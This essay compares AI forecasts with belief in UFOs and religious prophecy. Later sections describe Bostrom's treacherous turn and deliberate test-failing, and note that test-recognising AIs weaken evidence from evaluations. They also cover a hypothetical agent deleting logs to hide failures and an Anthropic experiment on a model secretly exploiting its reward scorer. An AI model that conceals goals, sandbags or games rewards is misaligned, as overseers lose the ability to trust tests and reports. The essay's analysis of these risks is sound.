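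Belief in advanced AI, unlike belief in flying saucers, helps to make itself true, because believers invest in AI and their money buys chips that make it better. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls such spending on giant data centres faith-based investment. Since the trend rises partly because investors expect it to, it could also flatten if they lose confidence.

In a 1953 talk, the chemist Irving Langmuir described what he called pathological science, the study of things that aren't so. One symptom is an effect that stays near the limit of detection however much the instruments improve, and flying saucers were among his examples. AI measurements have a mild form of this symptom, since the newest models are always the hardest to measure. But when METR added harder tasks in January, GPT-5's time horizon went up and the recent trend got steeper, whereas an illusion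 would have shrunk. The two arguments still differ only in degree here, because Neptune was also inferred from anomalies, and better telescopes made it clearer.

Both arguments become testable only when someone adds detail. AI forecasters regularly make predictions specific enough to test. For example, one who expects AI to reach a time horizon of one work month by September 2027 could be proved wrong in less than a year. A believer in visitors could in principle name the place where a craft will next appear, but such predictions are rare. Even for AI, a good score on next year's benchmarks would only indirectly support a claim about advanced AI.

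### Two hundred ends of the world

Critics who compare AI forecasts to prophecy think this scoring misses the point, because forecasts of this kind have always failed. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20, and that people will have heaven if they prepare and hell if they don't. Briggs says most arguments for large investments in making AI safe have the same form, and gives them almost no weight because every earlier claim of this form has been wrong.

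The record is certainly bad. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 announced dates for apocalyptic events, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Laplace, who explained the drift of Jupiter and Saturn, also devised a simple rule for records like this. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of

1 / (n + 2)

With 200 failures, the chance is about 0.5 percent.

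But the man in the story claims that a godlike being will come, that it may come soon, and that people's preparations will decide between heaven and hell. Advanced AI only has to match human experts. People could build it without bringing about either heaven or hell, so its arrival is more probable than all of his claims being true, and the failure of similar stories is weak evidence against it. Wikipedia's list also couldn't include a correct prediction of the end of the world, because nobody would be left to add it.

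Someone who groups AI forecasts with past false prophecies should still consider the evidence. Suppose recent progress is 50 times as likely if advanced AI is coming as it is if the forecast is another false prophecy. The resulting probability that advanced AI is coming depends heavily on how many independent failures the record contains.

| Independent failures | Chance from the record alone | Chance after the evidence |
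|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 70% |
| 5 | 14% | 89% |

The number of independent failures is well below 200, because many of the prophets were interpreting the same few chapters of the Bible. The ratio of 50 is invented and may be too high. No prophet on the list could point to a being that was already doing part of what the prophecy described, but engineers can often point to good progress on a technology that later stalls.

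In nuclear fusion, experiments that confine hot gas with magnets doubled their main measure of performance roughly every two years from about 1970 to the late 1990s, about as fast as chips improved. They also had a well-defined goal, a reaction that keeps itself going. Then progress by that measure almost stopped, because the next big step required a far larger machine, ITER in southern France, which is still under construction. Fusion should worry AI forecasters more than any prophecy, because its researchers had a real trend, a known cause and a clear goal, and the inputs still did not grow fast enough to sustain progress.

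### Choosing the reference class

Fusion and prophecy are two of many possible reference classes. One reader answered Briggs with the example of a physicist in 1942 who warns that atomic weapons are coming, perhaps in 10 years and perhaps in 100. The reader also described an Aztec in 1519 who hears that strangers have landed on the coast, ignores the news because his priests' prophecies have always been wrong, and soon loses his civilization. Briggs replied that the relevant class was claims about a godlike creature whose arrival brings paradise or ruin. People who have had this argument many times call it reference class tennis.

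Examples alone can't settle the question. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains about people who recall one false alarm, such as an old panic over coffee, and conclude that AI will be harmless too. He finds the same fault in an example used by his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard discovered how one could work. This shows that an expert can wrongly call something impossible, but everybody already knew that. A stronger argument would need a count of how often alarms are false, or how often experts wrongly rule things out, and Alexander doubts that such a count is possible.

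Past cases are most useful for predicting a new one when the same process produces both. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. A teacher who knows this can safely ignore the next student's detailed plan. A preacher interpreting scripture and an engineer timing programmers have much less in common than two students writing essays, so the preacher's record is weaker evidence about the engineer's prediction.

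Cegłowski's version of the objection is partly about the listener. In the Idle Words talk, he recalled driving home at night through the forests of Vermont while a radio host interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He got the same feeling from reading about superintelligence, and concluded that someone so easy to persuade should be wary of persuasive arguments. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk as recently as June.

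Yet Cegłowski granted much of the case for arrival. He accepted that thinking minds exist, called it easy for most people to accept that the brain is an ordinary arrangement of matter, and said that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He mainly objected to the claim that an AI would then rapidly redesign itself and overpower everyone. He joked that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a cat carrier, which bears on whether intelligence gives power over others but not on whether a machine could do Hawking's job.

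Some of his other objections are weaker now than when he made them. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it by experiment, which was fair in 2016. People now test AI's capabilities every week, though they still can't test what a superintelligence would do. He also noted that AI was succeeding through huge amounts of data and fairly simple networks, and doubted that this would lead to machines that improve themselves. That approach has since taken AI much further than he seemed to expect, and developers now use AI to help build its successors.

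MIRI answered the charge that belief in advanced AI is religious by pointing out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart only by looking at the arguments and the results. MIRI also gave the example of Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder often credited with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, a listener who judged only by track records would have dismissed him, since hardly anyone in history could truthfully make that claim. Judging this way is nearly always right, but it misses every exception. In 2017 believers in advanced AI had mainly arguments to offer. They now also have results, which makes the comparison with medicine much stronger.

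Critics who trace the idea of superintelligence back to religion are often right about the history. Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that technological civilization was building a planetary brain. Late medieval theologians also worried about a will with unlimited power and no moral limits, much as people now worry about AI. But Moynihan takes the risks of AI seriously, and warns only that old religious hopes can distort how people think about it, for example by leading them to expect a final answer to all of history's problems. That is good advice for anyone writing about life after advanced AI, but it has no bearing on whether companies can get the chips for their next data centres.

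### An AI that passes every test

John Danaher, a sympathetic critic, makes a more precise comparison with religion in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). His comparison concerns what AI might want, and he begins with an old argument against God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would not allow suffering that serves no purpose. Some suffering seems to serve none, such as that of a deer burning unseen in a forest fire. So God probably doesn't exist.

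Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons that human minds can't grasp, so people can't judge whether suffering that seems pointless really is.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues similarly that an AI may be unsafe to release even if it always behaves well in repeated tests in a sealed environment. An intelligent AI with harmful goals would also behave well, because it would want its makers to release it. It would act on its real goals only once it was too strong for anyone to stop, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Both Bostrom and the sceptical theists refuse to infer how things are from how they seem, because a superior mind may have plans that people can't see.

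Danaher thinks this refusal leads to serious problems. Bostrom says an AI might also hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose. In that case a dangerous AI may already exist, and Danaher suggests that Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, might be hiding their abilities now. Danaher describes two responses without choosing between them. One is that this is absurd and Bostrom should drop or revise the idea. The other is that Bostrom is right and should be far more worried, in which case people should stop all AI research and hope it isn't too late.

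Bostrom's worry has a reasonable part, which tests can address, and a part that no test can address. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is hiding harmful goals. If it would hide them perfectly, it would pass every test just as a harmless AI would, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance is still 10 percent after a million tests. The same problem arises with alien visitors who hide completely. But suppose an AI with harmful goals would give itself away in one test out of 100. It would then have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of passing 300 independent tests. If the AI passes them all, the chance that it has harmful goals falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent.

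Testing is therefore useless only against perfect concealment, and nobody has shown that an AI's concealment would be perfect. But the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. An AI that can recognize a test might pass all 300 for the same reason, and then 300 passes would provide little more evidence than one.

This doesn't weaken the forecast that advanced AI will arrive, because the forecast is about abilities and Danaher's argument is about an AI's motives. Danaher says that legitimate concerns about AI risk can easily survive the argument. Abilities are much harder to fake than motives. A strong chess player can lose on purpose, but a weak player can't win just by deciding to. Likewise, an AI that produces a correct proof of a hard theorem must have had some way of finding it, whatever its motives. If AIs were deliberately hiding their abilities on tests, the measured curve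 would be too low and advanced AI would be closer than it appears.

But a forecaster shouldn't explain away a flat curve by saying that the AIs are only pretending to be less capable. A forecaster who does this is starting to argue like someone who believes in visitors who avoid cameras.

The claims about motives and arrival also have different supporters. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It says the book offers vague theory and parables instead of evidence. But Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's company works on automating jobs with AI. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he evidently sees no contradiction between that forecast and calling the case for doom unfalsifiable.

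### When extrapolation gets the same faults

People who believe in alien visitors can adjust the aliens' goals to fit each new fact. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten points out that forecasters can do much the same by choosing their measure after seeing the results. If a forecaster moves from test scores to time horizons to revenue whenever the current measure slows down, no slowdown will count against the forecast.

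Forecasters sometimes have to change the measure because tests saturate. They can do this honestly by naming the replacement while scores on the old measure are still rising, and by reporting both for a while. When models score 98 percent on a test, it has little room left to show improvement. But if they have been stuck at 60 percent for two years, the plateau reflects a real limit, and a forecaster who drops the test discards evidence of that limit.

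Heaven's complaint that the promised date keeps moving is fair for some forecasters. If someone says every year that advanced AI is ten years away, the forecast can't fail and the wait never gets shorter. Comparing the change in the expected wait with the time that has passed helps show whether a forecast has this problem. Cotra's median was about 2050 in 2020 and about 2040 in 2022, so her expected wait fell from 30 years to 18 in two years. Prophets whose date has passed can only choose a later one, but AI forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, so they are at least responding to something. It may not always be good evidence, since Kokotajlo moved the date for one of his thresholds earlier partly because a new model had impressed him.

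The vague end point is the most serious of these faults. Tech Policy Press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, says he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. Without a clear definition, nobody can check whether a forecast of AGI has come true. A profit of 100 billion dollars, the threshold in OpenAI's leaked agreement with Microsoft, would be easy to check, but a company could reach it without building AGI, for example by selling advertisements.

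When Cegłowski complained about vague definitions, MIRI replied that people can still reason with vague terms, as they do with "bald" or "rich". An argument goes wrong when a term changes its meaning partway through. For example, someone might say that AI gets more capable every year, meaning that its test scores rise, and conclude that it will soon be more capable than people, meaning at everything.

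The threshold for advanced AI is still vague, because "nearly all" intellectual work could mean 95 percent of it or 99 percent. As AI approaches it, enthusiasts will be tempted to announce the arrival of advanced AI too early, and skeptics will be tempted to decide that whatever AI has just learned to do never required much intelligence. Both could avoid this by writing down now which jobs an AI would have to do, and how well.

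### A machine that behaves oddly

Claims about a model's secret goals combine features of both arguments. Someone sees an AI do something strange and infers from this anomaly that it has a goal it isn't revealing. Such a goal, like an alien's, can explain almost any behaviour. But everyone agrees that the model exists, and researchers can run it again as often as they like.

If an AI coding agent sometimes deletes its log files after failing a task, it may be hiding its failures, or it may have learned to tidy up. Researchers can test this by giving it 200 similar tasks, 100 that it can do and 100 that are impossible. If it deletes the logs after 40 of the failures and 38 of the successes, it is probably tidying up. If it deletes them after 40 failures but only three successes, tidiness is a poor explanation. UFO investigators can't run a comparable test, because they can't make the same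 light appear repeatedly while varying whether a satellite is overhead.

Researchers can also examine an AI model's internal workings. In 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret aim, which was to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training. For example, the model had learned that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four other teams, who had not been told the aim, tried to work it out. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth failed. It could only exchange messages with the model, so, much like someone watching the sky for signs of a hidden agent, it had to rely on what it could observe from outside.

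The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers knew there was a secret aim to find. With an ordinary model, an investigator may be looking for a goal that isn't there. The true explanation may also be missing from the investigator's list, as it was for Vulcan. A model that threatens or lies in a test might be pursuing a plan, or it might be imitating people who threaten and lie in its training text. Some critics of AI doom prefer the second explanation because these failures look so human. The two explanations predict different behavior when lying stops being useful, so researchers can test them against each other.

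### Models that the public hasn't seen

People have claimed for decades that governments keep captured alien craft in secret hangars. AI companies do have powerful models that outsiders can't use, and someone new to the subject might think the two stories sound alike.

The reasons for believing in unreleased AI models are very different from the reasons for believing in captured craft. Every model on sale today was once unreleased, so the prior probability that a leading AI company has an unreleased model is close to 100 percent. Nobody has to infer that these models exist from anomalies, because the companies announce some of them, journalists report on others, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining evidence inside Anthropic. Outsiders can also check some of the models' work. For example, a mathematician can check a proof from OpenAI's unreleased model without seeing the model. The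 supposed captured craft have produced nothing that anyone can examine.

This evidence is testimony, and a company may exaggerate a model's abilities to attract investors or understate them to avoid alarming regulators. Outsiders can therefore be much surer that an unreleased model exists than that it is as good as its makers say. Independent inspection and work that outsiders can check both help, but a company usually decides which results to publish, and its best results are a poor guide to its average ones.

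Someone could still reason about secret AI the way people reason about UFOs. Suppose share prices fall sharply one afternoon for no obvious reason, and a trader decides that a company's secret superintelligence is manipulating the market. The trader would be skipping many ordinary causes, including many that nobody could reconstruct afterwards. Because unreleased models exist, this explanation is a little less absurd than it would have been in 1990, but the price fall still isn't good evidence for it.

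### Whether advanced AI here makes alien machines more likely

If people can go from the first computers to advanced AI in a century or so, an older civilization could have done the same long ago. Expecting advanced AI on Earth might therefore seem to be a reason to take alien machines in the sky more seriously.

This argument has some merit. Machines could survive journeys that would kill living travellers, and could then wait for millions of years. They might also make Hanson's story a little easier to believe, because it needs a civilization that keeps to one policy for a very long time, and a machine might do that better than a series of governments. But progress in AI is not evidence of how often life begins, which may be the least likely step of all.

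Better technology also makes the empty sky harder to explain. Machines that could travel between stars could probably build things large enough for astronomers to see, or take apart stars for their energy and materials. As far as anyone can tell, the stars are undisturbed. The blurred sightings become stranger too, since machines that capable could surely avoid being seen.

The table puts invented numbers on these opposing effects, except that the first two figures for hard travel are Vinding's.

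| | Travel is hard | AI makes travel easy |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization exists that could have reached us | 10% | 10% |
| If so, it is here | 10% | 30% |
| If here, it has left the sky looking untouched | 50% | 10% |
| All three | 0.5% | 0.3% |

In this example, easier travel makes hidden visitors slightly less likely. But if 30 percent of such civilizations left the sky untouched, instead of 10 percent, the last figure would rise to 0.9 percent. Easier travel could therefore make hidden visitors more or less likely, and the effect is small compared with the uncertainty about whether other civilizations exist.

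Progress in AI should hardly change Hanson's and Vinding's estimates, because both already assume that the visitors' technology is far ahead of ours. It matters more for what the visitors would be like, since it makes them more likely to be machines than living creatures.
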